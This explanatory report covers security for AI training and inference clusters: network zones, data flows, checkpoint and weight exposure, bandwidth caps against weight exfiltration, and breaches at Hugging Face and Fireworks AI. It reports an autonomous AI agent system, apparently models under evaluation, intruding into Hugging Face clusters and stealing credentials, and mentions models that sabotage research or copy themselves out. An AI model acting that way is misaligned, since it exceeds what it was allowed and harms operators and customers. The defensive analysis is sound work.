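# Securing AI Training and Inference Infrastructure: Data Flows, Isolation and Built-In Security

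## What does it mean to build security into an AI cluster?

An AI cluster is a group of servers that share fast networks and storage, which organisations use to train and run AI models. The servers contain graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once, which suits the arithmetic of these models. Securing a cluster means controlling who can read, change or use what is on it. Some protections come from how engineers lay out the cluster, such as leaving no route between two machines. Others come from products and procedures that watch or filter a cluster that would run just as well without them. Most clusters have both kinds, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of the parts.

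### The parts of a cluster

*High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides a large computing system into four zones. One holds the servers that calculate and another holds the data. Users log in through an access zone, and administrators run the system from a management zone. The guide, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers supercomputers in general, but a draft NIST companion, *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), lists large-scale AI training among the uses of such systems.

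NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes the networks in a cluster of 576 servers with eight GPUs each. A compute network links the GPUs to one another. Cisco, documenting a similar design, says this network carries collective operations, in which many GPUs combine or share results. A second network connects the servers to storage. Ethernet carries the remaining traffic in two segments. Users and the cluster's own services use the in-band segment, which also connects to outside code repositories and data sources. The out-of-band segment connects to the management ports, through which an administrator can control a machine even when its operating system is down. NVIDIA says ordinary users never need direct access to those ports.

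The storage system is usually a parallel file system, which spreads files over many storage servers so many machines can read them at once. A scheduler, commonly Slurm or Kubernetes, decides which job runs on which servers. The scheduler is part of the control plane, the software that schedules jobs, issues credentials and configures machines. Model-serving software loads a finished model onto GPUs and answers requests from users.

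Training produces the model, a very large set of numbers called weights. GPUs read batches of training data from storage, run them through the model and measure how far its predictions are from the right answers. Each GPU uses this error to compute a gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to reduce the error. In the simplest arrangement, each GPU holds a full copy of the weights and works on a different batch. The GPUs average their gradients over the compute network, update every copy in the same way and repeat the cycle, often for weeks. The job periodically saves a checkpoint so that it can resume after a crash. A checkpoint contains a copy of the weights and usually the training procedure's internal state, so anyone who copies one has the whole unfinished model.

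Inference is the use of a trained model. The serving software loads the model's weights into GPU memory. When a prompt arrives over the ordinary network, the model computes the next word or fragment of a word, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The same GPUs often serve many users at once. For a defender, inference differs from training mainly in who supplies the input. A training job mostly uses code and data that the organisation chose, while a public inference service accepts text from strangers and sends text back to them.

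### What needs protecting, and from whom

Training data may include personal records or licensed material, and an intruder who can alter the data can alter the model. Prompts and outputs matter because users type confidential information into models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rival can also use outputs to distil the model, that is, to train another model to imitate it. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens with which people and programs prove who they are, and each is as valuable as the access it gives. Computing time is also an asset because it is expensive, and an intruder can steal it by running private jobs without copying any data.

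These assets also exist outside the storage system. The inventory in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) includes gradient updates, experiment records, monitoring dashboards and the configuration of the software that builds and deploys the model.

Most of the value of a training run ends up in one set of files, the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares stolen weights to openly released ones, but notes that the thief may run them without any of the usual mitigations. It reports no known case of confirmed, publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025. Thefts could still have gone undetected or unreported, because copying a file leaves the original in place and victims have reasons to keep quiet.

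Four kinds of adversary matter for a cluster. In the table below, a tenant is a customer, department or team that shares infrastructure with others and should not see the others' data.

| Adversary | Starting position | What the adversary can already do |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | No privileged access to the cluster | Send requests and crafted input to any service within reach |
| Another tenant | A legitimate job on the same infrastructure | Run code beside other tenants' jobs and observe shared hardware |
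| Insider | Valid access through work for the organisation | Use real credentials for a wrong purpose |
| Infrastructure operator | Control of the machines themselves | Read unprotected memory, intercept unencrypted traffic, change configurations |

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware protection for AI agents, includes much the same outsider, tenant and operator as the table, but replaces the insider with a compromised AI agent. These two categories are compatible, because an agent with valid credentials occupies an insider's position. Thiergart and colleagues class a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the cluster as a distinct form of insider threat.

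The categories describe where an adversary is positioned but not how capable it is. Thiergart and colleagues design against operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, but many intruders are far weaker. One company can also fit more than one row. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on rented machines, distrusts the cloud provider as operator of the host software but trusts it not to tamper physically with the chips.

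Shared platforms attract attackers because one break-in may expose many companies' models, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). The report also cautions that hosting models on private machines does not guarantee security. An organisation that owns its cluster does not have to worry about an outside operator, but it must still guard against outsiders and insiders, and against tenants if several teams share the GPUs.

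### Two kinds of control and a test

An architecture-level control is a protection built into the system's design. The design determines which components can reach which data, by what path and with what keys. An add-on control is a product or procedure placed on or around an existing system, and an administrator could remove it without changing the system's design.

NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) makes a related distinction between structural security requirements, which concern the passive protection an architecture provides, and functional ones, which concern the active protection that features and devices provide. The two distinctions overlap but are not the same. For example, encryption is an active mechanism in NIST's sense, but a designer can distribute the keys so that one tenant's jobs cannot decrypt another's files, which makes the encryption part of the architecture.

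Security can also be built into a cluster after it is running. An engineer can change the architecture of a five-year-old cluster in an afternoon by deleting a route. Buildings and chips are harder to change. Thiergart and colleagues warn that organisations cannot retrofit some protections at short notice, so their draft standard begins with the requirements that take years to meet.

In practice, you can tell the kinds of security apart by asking whether the protection still holds if nobody watches an alert, and whether it still holds if an intruder controls the component next to it.

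A bandwidth cap in the same draft standard passes this test. The most sensitive servers sit in an enclosed part of the network, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. With hypothetical figures of one terabyte of weights and an exit limit of 100 kilobytes per second, a full copy would take ten million seconds, or almost four months, whether or not anyone noticed the attempt. An intruder who controlled a server inside the enclosure could not speed it up. Thiergart and colleagues state that the weights must be much larger than the outputs that legitimately cross the boundary. They also keep monitoring in place alongside the cap, so that somebody has a chance to act during those months.

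### Three pairs

A training server rarely needs to reach the internet. If the network gives it no route there, stolen data cannot leave that way, even when no one is watching. A firewall alert about an unusual connection only helps if someone reads it before the transfer ends. The missing route also helps against an intruder who controls the training server, because routes are set on the switches. An intruder who controls the switches could add one. In the design that NVIDIA documents, the two Ethernet segments share physical equipment, and configuration keeps them apart. The air gap that Thiergart and colleagues require, with no connection to external networks at all, does not depend on that configuration.

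**Short-lived job credentials versus scanning for leaked keys.** The control plane can issue each job a credential that opens only that job's data and expires when the job ends, so a leaked copy soon stops working. A scanner finds keys that have leaked into code or documents, but a person then has to cancel them, and this often doesn't happen. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) reports that more than 64% of the leaked keys the company had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian attributes this to teams' fear that replacing a key will cause an outage. The company sells secret scanning and its sample covers public code of all sorts, so the figure is weak evidence about AI clusters in particular, but it does illustrate that a leak can be detected and still not be fixed. An intruder on the server can still use a short-lived credential while the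 job runs, and an hour may be long enough to copy a dataset. An intruder who controls the service that issues credentials can get into every job.

**Per-tenant encryption versus a data-loss filter.** A data-loss filter inspects outgoing traffic for content that looks sensitive and blocks or reports it. The question about the neighbouring component separates this pair better than the question about alerts, since a filter can block automatically. Guo and colleagues explain that the servers that mount a cluster's file system usually enforce its access rules, rather than the storage itself. A rogue machine that mounts the file system therefore has complete control of the data. If each tenant's files are encrypted with their own key, and the keys are stored elsewhere, that machine cannot read the files, although it can still delete them. A filter at the edge of the cluster does nothing about the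 theft inside, and an intruder may get past it by compressing or encrypting the data before sending it out. Per-tenant encryption also leaves a gap, because GPUs ordinarily compute on decrypted data.

Each of these controls depends on a component, whether the switches, the credential service or the key store, and fails if that component is compromised. The second question tests whether an intruder is likely to gain control of that component first.

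### Where the line blurs

File permissions are hard to classify under the definitions because their effect depends on the attacker. They are part of the storage system's design and work without supervision, so they count as architecture-level protection against a tenant with an ordinary account. But they give no protection against an intruder who has administrator rights on a server that mounts the files.

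A firewall on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, is harder to classify as built-in or added on. Someone buys and configures it as a product, which suggests an add-on. But the card can enforce rules independently of the host server, so an intruder who takes over the server's operating system does not automatically control it. If all the server's traffic passes through the card, the rules still apply. However, they apply only to that card's traffic. The servers in NVIDIA's design have separate ports for the compute network, so rules on a card that handles storage traffic do not affect traffic leaving through those ports.

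An API gateway is a program that receives requests for a model, checks who sent them and passes them on. The NIST rule on boundary protection that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce lists gateways, routers and firewalls as "managed interfaces" and requires external connections to run through them. A gateway serves the purpose of that rule, and is part of the architecture, only if the model servers refuse every connection that does not come from it. Otherwise, an intruder can bypass the gateway by connecting to the model servers from another machine inside the cluster.

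The classification therefore depends on how a control is deployed rather than on the product's name. A DPU firewall or an API gateway counts as an architecture-level control when traffic has no other path, it denies everything the policy does not expressly allow, and the component it restrains cannot reconfigure it. Otherwise it counts as an add-on. One product can include both kinds of control. A gateway's refusal of unauthenticated requests may be architectural, while its search for suspicious wording in prompts is still an add-on filter. Product documentation seldom makes this distinction. NVIDIA's *Security*, a page on securing an AI platform, presents restrictions on traffic between services alongside image scanning and audit logs as layers of one strategy.

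### What researchers regard as unsolved

Several architecture-level controls that would pass the test do not yet exist in usable form. The fullest list is in *AI Security Priorities*, a field-wide research agenda that Gekker, Steratore and colleagues published in July 2026. They began with five interviews and about 60 candidate projects, then asked 14 experts at a workshop to add projects and score the importance of each. Seven more experts estimated the effort each would take. The result is 18 priority areas, many of them about policy and staffing.

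Confidential computing ranks fourth in importance. It uses hardware encryption and isolation and is meant to hide data from a machine's operator during processing. Most current work covers inference, and Gekker and colleagues call for designs that also protect training, where datasets and checkpoints are just as sensitive. They also report that there is no common standard for attestation, the signed hardware report of what software and configuration a machine has loaded. A customer with chips from two makers therefore has no uniform way to check both.

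Another item on the agenda is a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computation on them inside. It is probably several years from production, and it would not prevent distillation, because the device still has to release answers. The agenda also includes network equipment with a mathematical proof that a given machine cannot send out more than a set amount of data, a stricter version of the bandwidth cap. According to the agenda, no commercial testing service can fully imitate a well-resourced state attacker, so even a finished design could not be tested realistically.

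The ranking deserves less weight than the list of gaps. Before averaging, the researchers converted the experts' scores from 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. Ten experts who all answer 4 give a project an average of 10; if three of them switch to 5, it jumps to 37. They then calculated cost-effectiveness as

average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

By that measure, the weight module scores 0.03 and a shared library of security guidance scores 2.29, although the module's importance score is four times as high. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits, and the agenda recommends more of both. The paper discloses this. RAND, the research institute that employs several other authors, had independent reviewers check for bias.

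Gekker and colleagues lean towards architecture for AI agents. Agents change software and configurations faster than people can review the changes, which creates pressure to enforce security "structurally", and the agenda recommends giving each agent a short-lived identity limited to its task. This argument is based on engineering reasoning, not incident data. A study of whether organisations that score well on security assessments have fewer incidents would supply some data, but the agenda lists it as a project still to be done.

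## What data moves through an AI cluster, and where can it be read or changed?

A data flow is a transfer of data from one component to another. To describe one, an engineer needs to know its source, destination, contents and size, and who has permission to make it. A flow can happen once, like a dataset download, or repeat every few seconds for weeks.

The network that carries a flow largely determines who else can reach it. Oracle, which rents out GPU clusters, lists an accelerator interconnect in addition to the networks already described. It joins GPUs within one server or across a few neighbouring ones. Compute networks generally use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving its operating system in each transfer.

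### A map of the flows

The table lists the data in order, from collection to logs. The second column lists people and components with ordinary access, and an intruder who takes over any of them gets the same access. The encryption column gives common defaults, which operators can change. The KV cache is the set of intermediate results that a language model keeps for text it has already processed.

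| Flow | Who can normally read it | Who can change it | Usually encrypted? | Effect of theft or alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection: outside sources to storage | Data engineers, storage administrators | The original publisher; anyone with write access to the storage | Yes on the internet; varies in storage | Theft exposes personal or licensed material; planted text can influence the model |
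| Preprocessing: raw data to training files | Preprocessing jobs and the engineers who run them | Authors of the preprocessing code; anyone with write access to the results | Varies | One altered filter affects every model that trains on the files |
| Loading: storage to GPU servers | The training job; storage and server administrators | Anyone who controls the storage or a cache in front of it | Often not inside the cluster | As for collection, but after any quality checks |
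| Gradient synchronisation: GPU to GPU | Every server in the job; anyone who can tap the compute network | Any server in the job | No | Theft can leak details of the training data; alteration changes every copy of the model |
| Checkpointing: GPU servers to storage | The job's owner; anyone with read permission; storage administrators | Anyone with write permission | Often in storage; varies on the way | Theft yields the whole unfinished model; training resumes from the altered state |
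| Weight transfer: training to inference servers | Every inference server; any store or relay on the way | The trainer; any store or relay on the way | Often not inside the cluster | Theft yields a working model; users get answers from an altered one |
| Prompts: user to model server | The gateway, the serving software and their administrators | The same | Yes as far as the gateway; often not beyond it | Theft exposes confidential text; alteration changes the answer |
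| KV-cache transfer: server to server | Both servers; anyone who can tap the network | Both servers; any machine with permission to write to their memory | No | Theft can reveal the prompt; alteration corrupts the answer |
| Outputs: model server to user | As for prompts, plus any tool or scoring model that receives them | The same | As for prompts | Theft exposes answers and helps a rival to imitate the model; alteration misleads the user |
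| Logs: every component to a log store | Operators, developers, sometimes an outside monitoring company | Log administrators; any component that writes entries | Often on the way; readable to anyone with search access | Theft exposes prompts as plain text; deletion hides an intrusion |

### From collection to the GPUs

Encrypting a dataset download stops a third party from altering the data in transit, but doesn't protect against a publisher who altered it beforehand. The *Security Policy* for PyTorch, one of the most widely used software libraries for training models, classes any model built on data from unknown sources as untrusted.

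Preprocessing removes duplicates and unwanted material, splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and replaces each token with a number. Anyone with the list that matches numbers to tokens can turn the resulting files back into text, even though the files look unreadable. Developers often publish that list.

Preprocessing can also send source text through several companies' machines before training starts. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters trained its own models on rented GPUs. The company prepares its data with one cloud provider and trains with another. It also generates artificial training examples with other models, through software that works with any inference provider.

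Loading tokens moves little data compared with the flows that follow. A training step that uses four million tokens, at four bytes each, reads 16 MB.

### What one training step sends

Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters (weights) is trained on 64 GPUs, eight to a server. The training uses plain data parallelism, the simplest arrangement, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model. After processing its share of a batch, each GPU has one gradient value per parameter, which comes to 16 GB at two bytes per value.

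The GPUs now need the average of their 64 gradients. They compute it with an all-reduce, a collective operation in which every participant contributes a set of numbers and receives the combined result. Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for AI Network Fabrics*, a draft for the internet standards body IETF, describe the common ring version, in which each GPU sends only to its right-hand neighbour:

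1. Each GPU divides its 16 GB into 64 chunks of 250 MB.
2. In each of 63 rounds, every GPU sends one chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own values. At the end, each GPU holds the finished sum for one chunk.
3. In 63 more rounds, the finished chunks travel around the ring until every GPU has all of them.

Each GPU sends 126 chunks of 250 MB, or 31.5 GB. For N GPUs and a gradient of size S, the amount is

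2(N − 1) × S/N, which is the same as 2(N − 1)/N × S.

The fraction approaches 2 as N grows, so doubling the number of GPUs hardly changes how much each one sends but roughly doubles the total. In the example, the total is about 2 TB per step. Most of it can stay within individual servers. If the ring runs through all eight GPUs in one server before moving to the next, only eight of the 64 links connect different servers, and they carry a total of 252 GB.

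This traffic normally has no protection of its own. According to PyTorch, its functions for distributed computing omit authorisation and encryption for speed. They accept connections from anywhere and run whatever work arrives, so anyone who can reach the network can run code with the training user's permissions. The *Security disclosure* for XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, also rules out encryption for the library's collective operations and recommends a secured network instead. Both libraries therefore rely on restricting network access to protect the gradients.

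Models that do not fit in one GPU's memory need sharded training, in which each GPU stores only a slice of the weights, gradients and other training data. An all-gather collects the slices of weights just before the GPUs need them, and a reduce-scatter sums the gradients and leaves each GPU with its own slice of the result. In each operation, every GPU sends (N − 1)/N times the size of the data, or 15.75 GB in the example. A common form of full sharding gathers the weights twice per step, once to compute the predictions and once to compute the gradients. With the reduce-scatter, each GPU sends about 47 GB per step.

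Full sharding also sends all the weights across the compute network at every step, so an eavesdropper who can record one server's traffic for a few seconds may get the model. With plain data parallelism, the network carries gradients but no weights once training is under way.

Other ways of dividing the work add other traffic patterns. A mixture-of-experts model passes each token to a few of its specialised parts. To do this, the GPUs use an all-to-all, in which each GPU sends different data to every other. Among 64 GPUs, that makes 64 × 63 = 4,032 separate flows. Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Training Network Fabrics*, still treat the all-reduce as the dominant operation for synchronising gradients under data parallelism.

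### What a checkpoint contains

The training procedure's internal state makes a checkpoint much larger than the model itself. A common recipe keeps these items for each parameter:

- a 2-byte copy of the weight for most calculations
- a more precise 4-byte copy that receives the updates
- two 4-byte running averages, one of past gradients and one of their squares, which the optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into updates) uses to set the size of each change

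That is 14 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for the example model. Other training recipes give different totals. A thief who only wants to run the model needs just the 2-byte copy, a seventh of the data. The rest is useful for continuing training.

Some checkpoint files can contain code as well as weights, which makes write access to them especially dangerous. PyTorch warns that "models are programs" and that running an untrusted one is like running untrusted code. Its policy recommends safetensors, a more restricted file format, as the safest option. A safe format prevents the file from running an intruder's code when a server loads it, but does not show whether someone has changed the weights.

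### Weights on their way to inference servers

In ordinary use, operators copy a finished model to its inference servers as a file, once per release. Reinforcement learning (RL) requires regular transfers during training. The model writes answers to practice tasks, a program or another model scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to favour high-scoring answers. *WeightBridge* (2026), a paper on software for these transfers, describes the usual arrangement as one training engine and several inference engines that write the answers. The trainer has to send the new weights to the inference engines after each update.

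In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the trainer sends about 260 GB of weights to six inference engines after every step. The network could deliver the data to each receiving server in about 0.7 seconds, but the full update took 15 to 18 seconds because the software also had to gather, convert and load the weights. *fabric-lib* (2025) updates weights in 1.3 seconds for models of up to a trillion parameters, with 256 training GPUs sending to 128 inference GPUs. The training GPUs use RDMA to write directly into the inference GPUs' memory, without involving the software on the receiving servers. A receiver therefore has no obvious point at which to check an update and refuse it, unless the designers add one.

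The route that weights take through the cluster determines where else copies of them exist. The system in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) sends weights from GPU to GPU and keeps no copy in ordinary server memory or storage. *Laminar* (2025) instead uses relay programs that keep the latest weights in the servers' ordinary memory for any engine that needs them. According to *Laminar*, some older RL systems published their weights through a shared file system or database. That file system or database is another place where an intruder could read or replace the weights.

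Some weight transfers also leave the data center. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes training across up to four regions in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it reduced the data sent per step by a factor of 79, which would shrink a 16 GB update to roughly 200 MB. An update that small is much harder to notice than a full copy of the weights.

RL therefore removes a useful warning sign. If a model leaves the training servers only at release, any other transfer as large as the model is suspicious, but during an RL run such transfers are normal. The draft SL5 standard's cap on outgoing bandwidth can still work, but only if the trainer and the inference engines are on the same side of it.

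### Prompts, KV caches and logs

A user's prompt usually travels under encryption to a gateway, which has to decrypt it to check and route the request. What happens next depends on the serving software. The security documentation for vLLM, a popular open-source inference program, describes all communication between its servers as insecure by default and tells operators to put them on an isolated network. vLLM's API key protects only URL paths that begin with /v1. Requests to other paths on the same server can run or pause the model without a key, so the documentation recommends a gateway that forwards only approved paths.

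Software flaws can let more parties read a cluster's data. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-30202* describes a flaw in vLLM's multi-server mode that let any client with network access read internal inference requests.

Large services often divide the work on a prompt between two groups of GPUs. The first, called prefill servers, processes the whole prompt and builds the KV cache. The second, called decode servers, uses the cache to write the answer one token at a time. The cache has to travel between them. Its size per token is

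2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value.

The 2 is there because the model stores a key and a value for each token. The key helps later tokens to find relevant earlier ones, and the value holds the information they take from them. Layers are the successive stages of the calculation. Each layer has several KV heads, which are parallel sets of keys and values, and the head dimension is the number of entries in each key or value. If the example model has 32 layers and 8 KV heads of dimension 128, with 2 bytes per entry, the cache takes

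2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, per token.

A prompt of 4,096 tokens, or about 16 KB of English text, produces 512 MiB of cache. In *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Inference Serving Network Fabrics*, Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues (2026) do the same calculation for a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and get about 1.34 GB. They expect thousands of simultaneous requests to put a sustained load of several terabytes per second on the network.

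Although the cache is not text, an intruder with the same model can test a guessed prompt by computing its cache and comparing it with the real one, which is realistic where the weights are public. Inavolu and Hasan (2026), in *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs*, point out that the cache normally crosses the network unencrypted because RDMA bypasses the part of the operating system where the usual encryption tools work. Their talk promotes a hardware remedy, but the gap they describe is consistent with vLLM's own warning. Calabria and colleagues add that the receiving server's processor does not authorise each write, so alteration is a concern as well as eavesdropping.

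Outputs return to the user by the same route as prompts, but other systems may also read them. In the RL system that Chen and colleagues describe, a model on a separate group of GPUs scores the answers, though a hosted model elsewhere can score them instead.

Logs collect the data that passes through the rest of the cluster. The inference platform at Thomson Reuters handled 370 billion tokens in more than 40 million requests after April 2026. Logging that much text on a similar platform would take roughly 1.5 TB, at about four bytes per token. That is less than the example cluster's GPUs send one another in a single training step, but it would contain months of users' questions and answers in searchable form.

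### Copies multiply

In the example cluster, each of the 64 GPUs holds its own copy of the same 112 GB of training state, about 7 TB in total, before anyone saves a checkpoint. Retained checkpoints, caches and inference servers add more. Deleting or protecting the original file does not delete or protect these copies.

Chen and colleagues measured part of this effect on a platform that stores its master copies of datasets and models with its primary cloud provider but runs its GPUs in another company's cluster. The first time a job requests a file, the platform copies it to a cache beside the GPUs, and later jobs read it from there. Between February and August 2026, 278.7 TB left the primary cloud for this cache. Chen and colleagues calculate that the total would have been 16.13 PB, or 57.9 times as much, if every worker process in every job had fetched its own inputs from the master store.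 They put the avoided transfer fees at more than $1.4 million, though a team facing the larger bill would presumably have found some other way to save.

The cache makes the border between the clouds easier to monitor, since each file crosses it only once per cluster. But by the calculated baseline, more than 98% of the reading happens on the far side, where a monitor at the border cannot see it. The cached copy therefore needs access rules as strict as the original's. It can also be copied quickly, since one process can read from the cache at about 160 gigabits per second, fast enough to load the example's 112 GB checkpoint in under six seconds.

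The same platform copies documents in a similar way. During RL, the model looks up legal texts through an internal service, and the platform caches the results in each worker's memory, in a shared file system and in an archive for future runs. In a test of 125 training steps, these caches handled 98.2% of 329,389 lookups, which saved a great deal of work. If the service withdraws a document or restricts access to it, copies may remain in any of the three caches.

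### Too many bytes to inspect

If each training step in the example takes five seconds, the servers exchange about 50 GB of gradients per second, or more than 4 PB a day, for a model that is small by current standards. A device that inspected all this traffic would have to keep up with the compute network without delaying it, because the GPUs wait for one another at each step.

Even a fast enough device would have few recognisable patterns to detect. A filter can recognise a credit card number or a password because each has a known form. A gradient is a long series of numbers with no such form, and an altered value looks much like a correct one. The device would also need to be in the network, since monitoring software in the server's operating system does not capture the contents of RDMA transfers.

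The size of a data flow is also a poor guide to how sensitive it is. In the example, the training text is 16 MB per step and the gradients are 16 GB per GPU, yet the text is far easier to misuse. It is more practical to inspect small flows, such as prompts and logs, in full and to check large ones by source, destination and size.

### How far one change spreads

Synchronisation keeps the copies of a model identical, so it spreads errors as well as correct updates. Suppose an intruder on one of the 64 GPUs adds an error *e* to a gradient value before the all-reduce. The average shifts by *e*/64, and every GPU applies the same shift. The intruder can therefore produce a shift of a chosen size by adding an error 64 times as large. Many training programs limit the overall size of a gradient, which reduces the damage in one step, but an intruder with time can repeat small changes.

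Comparing the copies would not expose this, because they still match. It would expose a cruder attack in which the intruder alters a finished chunk in the second half of the ring. Only the GPUs further along then receive the wrong values, so their copies of the model differ from the rest, and so do the copies' checksums (short codes computed from the data).

Checkpoints preserve the change, so going back to an earlier checkpoint undoes it only if that checkpoint was saved before the first alteration. An intruder with write access to storage can alter a checkpoint instead of the gradients, and all 64 GPUs will load the altered checkpoint when the job restarts from it.

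In RL, the inference engines also receive the altered weights at the next update. The trainer then learns from answers they generate with those weights, so the alteration can feed back into training.

Altered KV-cache entries usually last for a shorter time. They affect one conversation, or several if the server reuses the cache for prompts that begin with the same text. The system in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* clears its KV caches at every weight update to avoid mixing results from different versions of the model, which would also remove any entries an intruder had changed.

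After an alteration, the operator has to find everything it affected. The catalogue that Chen and colleagues use records which job produced each dataset or model and which jobs later used it, so an engineer who discovers a corrupted dataset can list every checkpoint that depends on it. But the catalogue tracks stored files, so it does not cover a gradient altered on its way between two GPUs, which is never stored as a file.

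## How have attackers broken into AI platforms?

In the incidents described below, the intruders got in through software that accepted outside input or with a valid credential, and then looked for more credentials. None of the victims reported an intruder intercepting gradients or KV caches, which usually cross a cluster's internal networks unencrypted.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish and download models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that began with a malicious dataset. The company's systems process datasets automatically, and the intruder used two parts of that process to run code on a processing worker, a program that prepares datasets on one of the company's servers. One part let a dataset supply its own loader, a small program that reads the data. The other filled in templates in a dataset's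 configuration file, and a flaw let text in the file act as instructions.

From the worker, the intruder took control of the server it ran on and collected credentials for the company's cloud services and clusters. The intruder used these credentials to move into several internal clusters over a weekend. Security engineers call this spread from the first compromised machine to others "lateral movement". Hugging Face doesn't explain why a server that handled strangers' files could access such credentials.

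The intruder got into a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and obtained several credentials that its services use. When the company published its account on 16 July, it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached partners' or customers' data. It found no evidence of changes to public models or datasets, and its checks of the software it distributes came back clean. Checking the public models mattered because anyone who altered a popular one could reach everyone who downloads it.

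Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise in security records. Several signals together pointed to a compromise. The company had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, because an autonomous AI agent system had carried it all out in many small steps. Staff first sent the logs to commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack code. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on the company's own machines, which kept the credentials in the logs inside the company. They finished in hours what would usually take days. OpenAI later identified its own models, which it was evaluating at the time, as the source of the attack.

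Hugging Face closed both code paths, rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened the rules on which workloads its clusters accept. Serious warnings now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that some took longer to reach them over that weekend.

### Fireworks AI, October 2026

Fireworks AI runs and trains models for more than 10,000 business customers. It suffered two breaches in less than three weeks.

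Fireworks AI discovered the first of two hacks on 6 October. An intruder had used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), citing the company's bulletin, reports that the credentials gave access to secrets (keys and tokens) that a small number of customers had saved for evaluation jobs. Fireworks's first notice, on 9 October, mentioned only these secrets. A month later, the company added account and billing information to the list of affected data.

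*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the second breach began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research and development machines. The next day, they used the provider to reach those machines, ran an unauthorised job on them, and then accessed internal data, invoices, payment histories and datasets. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the stolen data included tens of thousands of files. Fireworks detected the breach on the day the criminals reached its machines, according to 杨.

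The intruders also accessed a few customers' incomplete models. The Bloomberg report places this in the first breach, while KIberblick's German account, *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026), places it in the second. Either way, Fireworks' confirmation of unauthorised access to weights, though not to a finished model, goes beyond what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* could document. If "incomplete" means that training was still under way, a thief with enough computing power could continue it.

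Fireworks revoked and replaced the affected credentials, removed excess privileges and restricted the network paths between its systems. It also temporarily suspended some services, including batch inference and self-service transfer of training datasets, and moved some training jobs into an environment with extra network and storage protection.

#### Effects on customers

Much of the known damage occurred at Fireworks's customers, and each lost data by a different route.

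Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant, had given Fireworks a key to a storage area that held records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes how an attacker obtained that key and copied data. The key was read-only, but a few of the records contained credentials that nobody had removed, and these gave the attacker access to business tools that Cursor's staff used. The attacker found archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials in those tools, including some that users had sent to the support team.

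On 29 October, the attacker used one of the newly stolen credentials to place malicious copies of Anthropic's popular Claude Code extension on the server cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace. The copies stayed there for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received one. The attacker had started with read-only access to old records, and two further rounds of stolen credentials gave them a chance to run code on customers' computers.

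Cursor says its own monitoring detected the unauthorised activity, but doesn't say when. It cancelled the key, moved all inference away from Fireworks, and replaced every credential in use on its internal systems. Where service providers allow it, Cursor now restricts credentials to certain network locations, so that a stolen copy won't work elsewhere. It also began scanning its code and some other internal data for stray secrets.

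Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had data exposed on Fireworks's systems. It had used Fireworks to classify conversations between its customers and its AI assistant. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that the exposed data included transcripts from fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces, and that most of the transcripts had no label connecting them to a person or company. Fireworks told Notion about the problem on 2 November, nine days after the second breach, but its first message mentioned only artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted its data at Fireworks a day later. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that real customer data might be involved, and on 9 November Notion wrote to the affected customers.

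Notion had not expected Fireworks to hold the transcripts. KIberblick quotes Notion's finding that Fireworks had kept data from the services Notion used, despite a contractual promise to keep none. Fireworks says that its inference service keeps no data by default and that it has no evidence of leaked prompts or outputs. Both statements could be true if the transcripts were in a batch job or dataset that the default did not cover, but neither company has published enough to show whether they were. Notion could not see from outside whether Fireworks was keeping its promise.

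Uber lost driver's licence data from a cloud environment that it had built for Fireworks to use. An attacker read the data with the vendor's valid credentials, and Uber's alerts never fired, according to David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*. Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers’ License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026) cites a California notice that also attributes the access to compromised credentials at a service provider. The breach exposed records of more than 149,000 people, Lilly (2026) reported in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*.

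### What thieves do with stolen AI access

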